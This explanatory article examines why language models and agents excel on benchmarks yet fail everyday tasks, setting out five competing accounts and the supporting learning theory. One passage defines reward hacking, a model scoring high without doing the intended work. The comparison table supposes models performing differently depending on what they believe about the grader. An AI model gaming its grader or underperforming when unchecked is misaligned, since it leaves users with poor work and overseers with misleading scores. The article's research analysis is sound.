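# Why AI models fail on tasks unlike their benchmarks

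## The gap between scores and performance, and the explanations offered

Large language models, AI systems that learn from text to produce text, score very high on many standard tests but still fail at ordinary work that looks no harder. Companies now also sell them as agents, which read files, operate software and carry out tasks for a user. Two results from November 2026 show this gap in one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A reporter gave it the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, and it answered all 74 correctly, according to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026). The results of ShellBench came out four days later. This benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) consists of everyday jobs such as reconciling receipts or planning a dinner. Opus 5.5 finished outside the top three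 of twelve models, so it passed at most 61.4% of its attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that in one task, the agents together failed to allow for a child's school pick-up in 79.5% of cases.

Ewington-Pitsos (2026), in *ShellBench*, based 100 tasks on more than 10 million user requests and placed each in a workspace of messy files and competing data sources. The requests are short, but the median workspace holds 188 files (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). Ninety of the tasks have a written list of about eight criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every required one. An agent that met each of eight independent criteria 94% of the time would pass only 61% of such tasks, so an agent can get most of each job right and still have a pass rate near 60%. The harness, meaning the software that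 gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a task, made little difference on average, with pass rates from 42.9% to 45.2% across five harnesses. The highest rate belonged to OpenClaw, whose foundation helped to build the benchmark. Individual models varied more between harnesses. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56% in one and 38.1% in another.

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to people. Everyone is better at some things than at others, so a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from human ones. For each task, the paper subtracts the human average μ from the model's score x and divides by the human standard deviation σ, which gives z = (x − μ)/σ, with extreme values capped. The jaggedness index J is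 the standard deviation of these z-values across tasks. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human baseline in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, so J = 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the baseline, and J fell to 0.91. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows that a model can become more capable and less jagged at the same time.

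Models sometimes fail on tasks where a person would hardly expect it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently. The prompts are not a fair sample of easy questions, because each began from a seed that at least one of five calibration models had got wrong. Still, each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every family, so their failures may come from applying a skill unreliably rather than lacking it. Here, "capability failure" means that a model fails a task because it lacks the skill or cannot apply it there. The term excludes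 cases where the model could use the skill but does not.

### Distributions, training and rewards

A distribution is a range of possible cases together with how often each kind occurs. For example, the receipts an accountant receives are mostly card slips and invoices, with an occasional handwritten note in a foreign currency. A benchmark distribution is the range of inputs, formats and scoring rules from which a benchmark's tasks come. Exam questions come one at a time, with all the necessary information and a known answer, while work requests leave out facts that are somewhere in old emails.

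A small move away from the benchmark distribution may lower scores a great deal. Neurohive's *ClawBench* reports that agents score 65% to 75% on tests that use static copies of websites, while the best agent completed 33% of a set of everyday online tasks. The move away from static copies cannot explain the whole drop, because the tasks also differ and the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has newer successors. Some benchmark builders try to make the gap smaller. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Tan and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes its tasks from real sessions between developers and agents.

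Developers train models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, and after each wrong guess, training slightly adjusts its internal settings to make the right prediction more likely. Developers don't have to choose which skills to teach at this stage because they use nearly all the text there is. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model tries tasks, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Someone has to choose these tasks, and companies build them as RL environments, which are practice settings such as a mock web browser or a spreadsheet with a job to do in it.

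The score comes from a grader, which may be a test suite, an answer key, a person or another model. A grader covers only what its designer chose to check, so a model can get a high score without doing the work the task's author wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A grader can also fail useful work. In ShellBench's dinner-planning task, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant, and 331 failed solely because the answer did not name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. How serious that omission is depends on whether the user has to justify the choice to anyone.

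An outcome reward is a single score for the final result of an attempt. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The model may take thousands of actions before it produces a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every action in the attempt. Training therefore reinforces wrong turns in a successful attempt along with the good steps, and discourages sound steps in a failed one. Working out which steps caused the result is called the credit assignment problem.

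Process rewards are scores for intermediate steps, and they provide more feedback for training. They could come from a value function, which is a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going so far. Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

### Five accounts of the gap

According to the coverage account, models fail on kinds of cases that had too few examples in training. Sutskever suggests that mistakes may reflect thin support in the pretraining data, though he admits that "support" is a loose term. Developers act on the same view whenever they respond to a failure by adding data. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner at which a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher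 replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. He was probably right about the macrophage, but jobs contain a great many such cases, most of them peculiar to one workplace, which makes it hard in practice to cover them all with training data.

According to the feedback account, models fail because of how they deal with the results of their own actions. The account has two versions. In the practice version, training gave the model too few chances to act, see what happened and revise. A commenter under Patel's post implies something similar, suggesting that enough varied RL environments might produce agents that can enter an unfamiliar situation and figure it out as they go. If this version is right, more and better training of the current kind would close the gap.

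In the retention version, the problem is that models don't retain what they learn after training. A person who makes a mistake on Monday remembers it on Tuesday, whereas a deployed model starts each new job with the same internal settings, regardless of what happened in the last one. Patel, the best-known advocate of this version, had already called continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, a huge bottleneck in a June 2025 essay. In OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the model that led on ShellBench, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praises how efficiently it learns to solve novel environments. That counts against the practice version, though less strongly because OpenAI selected the quotation. It doesn't count against the retention version, because a model can learn quickly within one session and keep nothing afterwards.

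According to the sparse-reward account, the outcome reward is at fault. One final score on a long task carries little information about which of many steps were good, so the model learns slowly or learns the wrong steps. Sutskever says that with a naive outcome reward, the model learns nothing until it proposes a solution. But he does not consider this the root problem. In his view, a value function makes RL more efficient, and developers can do anything without one that they can do with one, "just more slowly". That slowness may still be a severe limit. Patel cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that total RL computing would have to grow about a million times to give a boost similar to one GPT generation. Whether process rewards would fix this is also disputed. Patel pointed out in the interview that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, in its R1 paper, thought it hard to learn how promising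 a half-finished attempt is, and he added that a coder often starts with a wrong idea and then recovers. Sutskever answered that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning and that he expected value functions to come into use.

On the test-targeting account, benchmark scores overstate what models can do elsewhere because developers modelled training data and training tasks on the benchmarks. Practice on close imitations of the test questions is enough to cause this, even without contamination, the presence of actual test questions or answers in the training data. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, attributes benchmark gains partly to billions of dollars paid to experts for questions and worked answers aimed at the capabilities being tested. Morris and colleagues mention the hypothesis that RL may increase jaggedness because it rewards climbing toward specific goals. HeadTopics'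 *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that laboratories use standard evaluations to train and optimise models, and that Astra scored 80% on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, against 62.5% on ShellBench. The two tests have different tasks and different scoring rules, either of which could explain the gap, so it is not clear evidence of targeting.

The difficulty account is that the new tasks are harder than the old ones and that models, like people, do worse on harder tasks, so the gap needs no special cause. The research firm SemiAnalysis comes closest to this account in its case for its benchmark GDPx, which Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* summarises. The best model's pass rate was 12%. SemiAnalysis argues that older tests gave the model every detail it needed in the prompt, while a finance task in GDPx requires it to find the facts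 among about 2,000 files, with a default limit of eight hours. It is unsurprising if models do worse on such a task than on an exam question. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the failures at counting coffee mugs. Saying that counting mugs is hard for a language model explains nothing if "hard" only means that models fail at it. The account needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models' failures, such as how long the task takes people.

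These explanations can be true at the same time. Coverage and test-targeting especially overlap, since practice tasks modelled on tests leave other cases uncovered. The explanations still call for different remedies. More data will fix the problem if poor coverage is the only cause, but if the retention explanation is right, the problem will return in each new workplace.

### Sutskever's argument

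Sutskever finds it puzzling that models do very well on evaluations that look hard, yet their economic effect lags far behind. He gives the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and this cycle can repeat.

He offers two explanations. The first, which he calls more whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded, so they miss basic things. The second is that companies have to choose which tasks to use for RL. He says they have teams that only produce new environments, and that these teams want the models to do well on evaluations on release day. The teams therefore take inspiration from the evaluations, probably without intending any distortion. Patel commented that the human researchers are then the ones doing the "real reward hacking".

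Choosing training tasks to resemble tests would do little harm if models generalised well. A model trained on contest problems would then also be good at repairing bugs. Sutskever's explanation therefore also depends on models generalising poorly, which he illustrates with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models resemble a more extreme version of the first, because developers collect every contest problem and generate variations on them. He thinks the combination of test-inspired training tasks and weak generalisation could explain much of the gap, and he regards weak generalisation as the more fundamental of the two.

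Sutskever's premise about laboratories is second-hand, as he acknowledges with "from what I hear", and his student analogy leaves the important part unexplained. When asked what the second student had before the 100 hours, he said only that such people have "it". The best reply accepts his diagnosis of the training tasks but disputes how much follows from it. Patel sketched this reply in the interview, suggesting that if excellence in contests does not bring judgment about a real codebase, developers can add environments that train for judgment. Later results give this reply some support. On OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 49.3% and Astra reached 80% nine months later, so current methods can evidently make progress on ordinary work.

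However, OpenAI designed that test and reported the scores. They may have risen because Astra generalises better or because its developers added practice tasks that resemble errands. In the second case, the rise would not refute Sutskever's claim about generalisation. Patel named the alternative to adding more environments, which is to find a method by which learning in one environment improves performance in another.

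### Patel's argument

A week after publishing the interview, Patel argued that the laboratories' spending suggests they expect models to go on generalising poorly. A supply chain of companies now builds environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. Human workers do not need a special training phase to rehearse every program they might ever use. Patel reasons that building in these skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they will not, artificial general intelligence is not imminent. He takes that term to mean something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work.

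In the macrophage example, Patel grants that a laboratory could train a model to recognise macrophages, but he argues that it isn't worthwhile to do so for one biologist's slides and then train it again for her next small task. People are valuable, in his view, because they pick up such skills from a colleague's remark or from their own attempts, and even one person's tasks change from day to day.

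Patel answers two objections. The first is that present training will lead to an automated AI researcher, which will then solve learning from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that automating a researcher does not require teaching a model to make slides. The second objection is that building a skill in once is cheaper than having every copy learn it for every customer. Patel agrees for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

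The concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. If building in common skills saves money even for a model that can learn on the job, then laboratories would do it either way, and an observer can infer little from their spending about what they expect. The best reply came from the commenter under his post, who disputed the other half of the dilemma. The commenter argued that models might learn on the job without any change to their internal settings, by reading the material they are given and keeping notes in files. A large collective of agents might also learn together. It would notice from its own records and from customers that some skill was missing, build training environments for that skill, train on them and update the shared model. Such a collective could need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a new job faster, because tens of thousands of copies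 would be gathering the data. The commenter makes an exception for skills that nobody can practise in parallel, such as winning a war.

This reply makes the question one of cost and speed rather than principle. It does not show that notes work as well as memory, and one lab's way of preparing slides may never supply enough cases for a training run. Patel's own forecast is less stark than his dilemma. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but he thought human-level learning on the job was another five to ten years away.

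### Where the accounts diverge

All five accounts can explain the same failure afterward, so the table compares them by what should happen, under each account alone, when one thing changes and the rest stays the same. In the last column, the change is telling the model that nobody will check its answer, or that the checker wants sources. This adds no skill, so if the score changes a lot, the model already had the skill and was not using it, and that part of the gap was not a capability failure.

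| Account | Add a few examples of the rare case to training | Let the model retry after seeing the result | Reward the steps in training | Swap in fresh items of equal difficulty | Change what the model believes about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Large gain on that kind of case, little on others | Little gain, unless the result supplies the missing knowledge | Little gain on cases that are still missing | No drop if the items are of familiar kinds; a drop if they are of rare kinds | No change |
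| Feedback: too little practice | Little gain, unless the examples show errors and their repair | Little gain at first; much more after training on revision | Gain only if the rewarded steps include revising | No drop on one-shot questions | No change |
| Feedback: nothing retained | Gain on that case; the next workplace needs its own examples | Gain within the session, gone in the next one | No change in what the model retains during use | No drop on self-contained items; failures persist where local knowledge matters | No change |
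| Sparse reward | Little gain on long tasks | Gain if the result shows which step failed, little if it is only pass or fail | Large gain, and larger the longer the task | No drop | No change |
| Test-targeting | Higher score on tests with such cases, little gain in other work | No special prediction | Gap remains while the training tasks imitate benchmarks | A drop, largest where the old items had leaked into training | Some change if the model learned habits that suit one grader |
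| Difficulty | Little gain | Moderate gain, as for a person facing a hard task | No special gain on the new tasks | No drop | No change |

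## What theory predicts about rare cases, feedback and delayed reward

The coverage, feedback and sparse-reward explanations each rest on a mathematical argument. These arguments show how large an effect could be and which assumptions it depends on, but only experiments can show whether those assumptions hold for real models.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

In large collections of text, a few items appear very often and many appear rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that web text roughly follows a power law, in which an item's frequency falls as a fixed power of its rank. Under Zipf's law, the simplest case, the thousandth most common word occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports the same pattern for positions in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

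Suppose one kind of case has frequency p, and the training data are N independent draws from the same source. One draw misses the case with probability 1 − p, so all N miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is one million, the chances that the case occurs never, exactly once, and at least twice in the training data are about 37%, 37% and 26%.

Missing one such kind of case hardly matters, but there may be many of them. If 100,000 kinds each have a frequency of one in a million, they make up a tenth of all the cases the model will meet. About 37,000 of these kinds, accounting for 3.7% of all cases, will be absent from the data. With ten times as much data, the chance of missing any given one falls to about 1 in 22,000. But under a power law there are even more kinds with a frequency of one in ten million, and about 37% of those will be absent from the larger dataset.

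The calculation assumes that the training data and the later work come from the same source, which they usually don't. The biologist in Patel's example sees her own slides every day, but the web may contain none like them. A model learns a case only if it appears often enough in the training data, and failing to learn it matters more the more often it comes up at work.

A model may learn little from a rare case even when the case is in its training data. Badhe and colleagues point out that the expected adjustment to a model for a given fact is proportional to the fact's frequency, and later adjustments for common material can overwrite it. A model can also do better on average by guessing the common answer than by learning the rare one, for instance by assuming that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. This suggests that failures of coverage can be recognised by wrong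 answers that would be right for a similar but more common case.

### Feldman's argument for memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asks why accurate classifiers fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, even though this goes against standard theory. By his definition, a system has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label far more often when trained with the example than without it, because it could not infer the label from the rest of the data.

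In his model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and lighting. When n training examples come from a long-tailed mixture, many subpopulations contribute only one example. Some of these singletons are from what he calls atypical subpopulations, with a frequency around 1/n. Memorising such an example helps, because others like it will turn up later. Other singletons are outliers, from subpopulations so rare that memorising the example is useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so a learner must memorise both or lose accuracy on the atypical subpopulations.

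Feldman proves a lower limit on that loss:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the data. For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation. In a task with ten equally common classes, the optimal error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

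The argument holds only if subpopulations with a frequency around 1/n have a substantial total weight and the learner does not know in advance which subpopulations are common. The learner must also be unable to predict a subpopulation's label well without seeing an example from it, and once it fits one example, it must tend to be right about the rest of that subpopulation.

The assumption about unseen subpopulations matters most for language models, because it rules out much of what people mean by generalising. A model that could work out a new case from its knowledge of others would not need an example of it. Sutskever complains that current models are poor at working out new cases this way. Feldman's theorem shows what follows if he is right, but it can't establish that he is.

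Some evidence fits the theory. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the result, which prevents a model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites models that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 82.7% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) with such training, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. However, private training also adds noise, which may lower accuracy for other reasons. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was, by its own account, the first empirical check of the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), still describes it as unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

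*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, adding a few examples of a rare case would improve performance on other cases too, and the coverage account would predict wider gains from new data than its simplest form does.

### Skills in order of frequency

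In Feldman's model, a single example of a subpopulation can be enough. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume instead that each skill takes a certain number of examples to learn. They wanted to explain why a language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls smoothly as models grow, while specific abilities often appear suddenly. They suppose that prediction depends on separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, that a model has either learned a given one or not, and that models learn the most useful ones first. They also assume that how often the kth skill is needed to predict text follows a power law, p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

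Suppose learning a skill takes τ examples. A dataset of D samples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the model learns every skill up to the rank n at which D·p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Each unlearned skill adds to the loss in proportion to its frequency, and their total is proportional to n^−α. The overall loss curve is smooth because it averages many small jumps.

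Under this theory, average loss is a poor guide to how many rare skills a model lacks. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. If α has that value, doubling the number of skills learned takes about 2.1 times as much data and lowers the part of the loss that training can remove by less than 6%.

They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. Each subtask is to determine whether a particular three of 100 bits contain an odd or even number of ones. As the training data grew, small networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the problem was designed to have separate skills. In the Pythia models, the loss on most word pieces improved at several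 model sizes rather than one, which suggests that most predictions draw on several skills. The largest model also departed from the trend.

The speed of learning is also uncertain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time. Its predicted rates of improvement seem closer to published results, although the paper does not claim that the model fully describes scaling.

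If models acquire skills in order of their frequency in training text, a model may easily answer an exam question that needs only common skills but be unable to do a chore that needs one uncommon skill, even if people find the chore easier. Under the coverage account, jaggedness would then come from the difference between what is common in text and what is easy for people.

### Copying an expert

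The classic theory behind the feedback account comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert, such as a human driver. The training data contain the situations, or states, that the expert reached and what the expert did in them. Once the system acts for itself, its actions determine which states come next. One bad turn may put its car at the edge of the road, where the expert never was, so the system has no example to copy.

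In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how fast such errors can grow. Suppose a task has T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The chance of a first mistake is then at most ε per step on average, or εT over the whole task. In the worst case the learner never recovers, so a mistake can increase the total loss by as much as T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of εT² on the added loss.

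For example, suppose ε is 0.1% and one mistake makes every later step wrong. Over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the expected number to about 18.8, almost four times as many.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites proofs that quadratic growth does occur in some problems. One proof concerns a predictor that always received the correct previous output during training and then had to rely on its own. Language models are in a similar position after pretraining, because they learned to continue text written by people but in use continue text that they partly wrote themselves.

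The remedy is to train the learner on states that it reaches itself. Let ε now be its rate of disagreement with the expert in those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert starts by performing the whole task and then hands over the steps to the learner one at a time, each handover adds at most u times the chance of disagreement at that step, so the total added cost is at most uεT. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the added cost grows like εT. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

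Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train a learner in this way:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the developers record the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't spend its time in irrelevant states.
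3. The expert says what it would have done in each recorded state.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. The developers repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that does best on a validation test.

The learner that drifted to the edge of the road now has an example of steering back. With unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one version of the learner will have an added cost of about uεT plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states the successive versions reached. It may be higher than the error rate on the expert's states, because there is more to learn. DAgger also needs an expert to correct the learner throughout training, which may be expensive.

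The difference between copying and correction may be smaller than these bounds suggest. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, with copying alone, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert can be kept to linear growth in T. The result holds when training penalises the learner according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, as language-model training does. It also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that one policy applies at every step, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. A longer demonstration then provides more evidence about that one policy. With n demonstrations, the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the task is. A departure adds at most T to the shortfall, so the total shortfall grows like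 T/n. Without further assumptions about the available policies, an expert who corrects the learner can't improve on this rate.

Ordinary text doesn't meet these conditions because people continue the same passage in different ways. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth returns in the worst case, but that growth is linear again under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse. The results for text generation were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues still think correction probably helps in practice, and that the usual assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

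This theory supports the practice version of the feedback account only under certain conditions. RL already lets a model act in states it reached itself, so errors should compound less after RL, at least in settings that resemble the training environments. The theory does not address the retention version, which concerns whether a deployed model remembers a correction the next day.

### Independent errors and a constant hazard

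Long tasks would be hard even if errors never compounded. If a task has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of going right, and succeeds only if every step does, its chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The rare case above gave the same figure because an event with a one-in-N chance of happening has about a 37% chance of not happening in N tries. As the number of steps grows, the expected number of mistakes rises linearly, but the chance of a flawless attempt falls exponentially.

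Toby Ord, whose estimate of RL's cost Patel cited, has proposed a continuous version of this model for AI agents. He measures a task's length by the time a person needs for it, and assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in each minute. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds.

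A constant hazard fits the difficulty account well, since longer tasks offer more chances to fail. If any mistake counts as a failure, Ord's model and a model with compounding errors predict the same success rate however long the task is, because nothing after the first mistake can change the score. Compounding affects the score only if the grader gives partial credit, if the agent could still have recovered, or if minor mistakes make a later fatal one more likely.

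With minor mistakes, the hazard would rise during a task, but averages over many tasks can hide this. If some tasks are much more error-prone than others of the same length, average success falls more slowly with length than a constant hazard predicts, which could cancel the effect of a rising hazard within each task. A good fit to Ord's curve is therefore weak evidence about what happens during a single attempt.

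### Ten stages and one final score

Another problem with training on long tasks is that the model has to learn something from failed attempts. For example, a model might pass each stage of a ten-stage task half the time. An attempt ends at the first failed stage, and the grader gives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. On average, one attempt in 2^10 = 1,024 succeeds.

Some training methods have the model attempt the same task several times and compare each score with the batch average. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a batch of 16 is 1 − (1023/1024)^16, or about 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of batches, every score equals the average of 0, so the comparison provides no training signal. The model passed about one stage per attempt in those batches, but the scores don't reflect that partial progress.

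Information theory measures how little these scores convey. An outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of information. A success that happens once in 1,024 attempts therefore carries 10 bits, and a failure carries about 0.0014 bits, for an average of about 0.011 bits per attempt. Knowing the stage at which each attempt failed would provide about 2 bits, roughly 180 times as much. These figures are upper limits, and a poor method will extract less.

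The problem shrinks rapidly as the model gets better at the individual stages.

| Chance of passing each stage | Attempts that succeed | Batches of 16 with at least one success | Average information per final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 bits |
| 60% | 0.6% | 9% | 0.05 bits |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37% | 0.19 bits |
| 80% | 10.7% | 84% | 0.49 bits |
| 90% | 34.9% | 99.9% | 0.93 bits |

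Outcome rewards can thus work well on a task the model already does moderately well and fail almost completely on a somewhat harder one. Developers can avoid part of the problem by starting with shorter or easier tasks. Scoring each stage also helps, but it doesn't give the model equal practice at every stage. Only one attempt in 512 reaches the tenth stage, so the model has to improve at the early stages before it can learn much about the late ones.

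### Credit assignment and value functions

If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a single success in a batch of 16 attempts scores 15/16 above the average, and each failure scores 1/16 below it. The credit assignment problem remains, because a simple method treats every action in an attempt alike, whether or not it helped. These errors average out over many attempts, because useful actions occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. The more actions each attempt contains, the more attempts are needed.

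A value function can reduce the number. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if the model first takes action a in that state. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the model's average behaviour in that state. In the ten-stage task, the value is 1/1,024 at the start, 1/32 after five stages and 1/2 after nine. It doubles each time the model passes a stage, so a method that uses these values can credit the model for passing a stage even if the attempt fails later.

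But the method must first learn the values. A common approach estimates the value of a state as the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. After a first success, the estimate rises for the state just before the end, and then for the states that lead to it. Until that first success, every estimate stays at zero unless the value function carries over something it learned on other tasks. This supports Sutskever's view that a value function only makes RL faster.

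### Whether step-by-step scores are necessary

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that process rewards have only a limited statistical advantage in one important setting, even though they look clearly superior in the ten-stage example. In this setting, the learner trains on a fixed collection of recorded attempts, and the total reward for each attempt is the sum of its step rewards. A learner given only the totals can fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It can then use this function to fill in the missing step rewards and train as if it had them from the start.

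It is surprising that this works, because an overestimate for one step could cancel out an underestimate for another. The proof relies on many attempts reaching the same state by different routes and continuing from it in different ways. The errors before that state then vary independently of the errors after it, so they can't keep cancelling each other, and large errors would show up in the totals.

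For a task with H steps and n recorded attempts, the resulting error is at most of the order of H^(3/2) × √(C/n), apart from a factor that depends on how many reward functions the learner considers. C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio, across every action in every state, of how often the new policy would take that action to how often the recorded attempts did. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of process rewards probably comes from limits of the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. Still, "statistically not much harder" can mean needing many more attempts. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many for the same guarantee.

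The condition on C also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the ten-stage example. A perfect policy always passes the tenth stage, but only one in 1,024 recorded attempts does, so C is 1,024. C would be the same for a learner with a score for each stage, because it too would have hardly any examples of late stages. The theorem compares two kinds of score on the same attempts, and neither works well if good attempts are rare.

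Jia and colleagues mention a further difficulty with language models when they discuss a method of learning from preferences. If each word piece counts as an action, the state is the entire text so far, so two attempts that begin differently never reach the same state again. C becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole attempts, and this ratio can grow exponentially with their length. The guarantee is then too weak to be much use for a model that writes thousands of words before it answers. It is more useful when a compact state, such as the current contents of a spreadsheet, describes the situation completely.

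Results also differ when the model keeps making new attempts as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns from final scores alone. The number of attempts it needs grows as the cube of the number of steps, again under assumptions about coverage and about the functions the learner can represent. But they also construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed to learn from final scores grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With a reward for each step, about d² attempts are enough.

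Jia and colleagues also analyse a way to score steps without paying people to judge them. The developers stop an attempt partway, have the model finish it several times and count the successes. The success rate estimates the value at that point, and the change in that rate after an action estimates the action's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that training on the advantages of any policy leads to the same best behaviour as training on the original rewards, whereas training on Q-values can lead to worse behaviour. In the ten-stage task, one continuation in 32 succeeds from the halfway point, so useful estimates require far fewer continuations there than at the start. Training experiments are needed to determine whether such scores improve real models.

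### The coverage principle

The coverage and sparse-reward accounts are connected, because RL can reward only what the model sometimes produces. If pretraining left the model with almost no chance of giving a good answer, training has nothing to reinforce. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, express this with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

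Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data, π(y | x) is the probability of that response in the data, and π̂(y | x) is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the share of responses in the data whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability in the data, so lower values are better.

The definition comes from Best-of-N, a procedure in which the model produces N responses and a grader picks the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works when the model has a good coverage profile, and fails when it doesn't. Average prediction error is a less reliable guide because it can be low even when the model almost never gives some responses. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data improved throughout training, but its coverage sometimes got worse.

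Their main theorem is that learning to predict the next word tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster with more data than the average fit does, without a penalty for longer responses. In one of their examples, a rare response has frequency p and the data contain fewer than about 1/p examples in all. The response may then be absent from the data, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. This is an infinitely large error by the usual measure of average fit, but it worsens the coverage profile by at most p, because the response is needed only that often.

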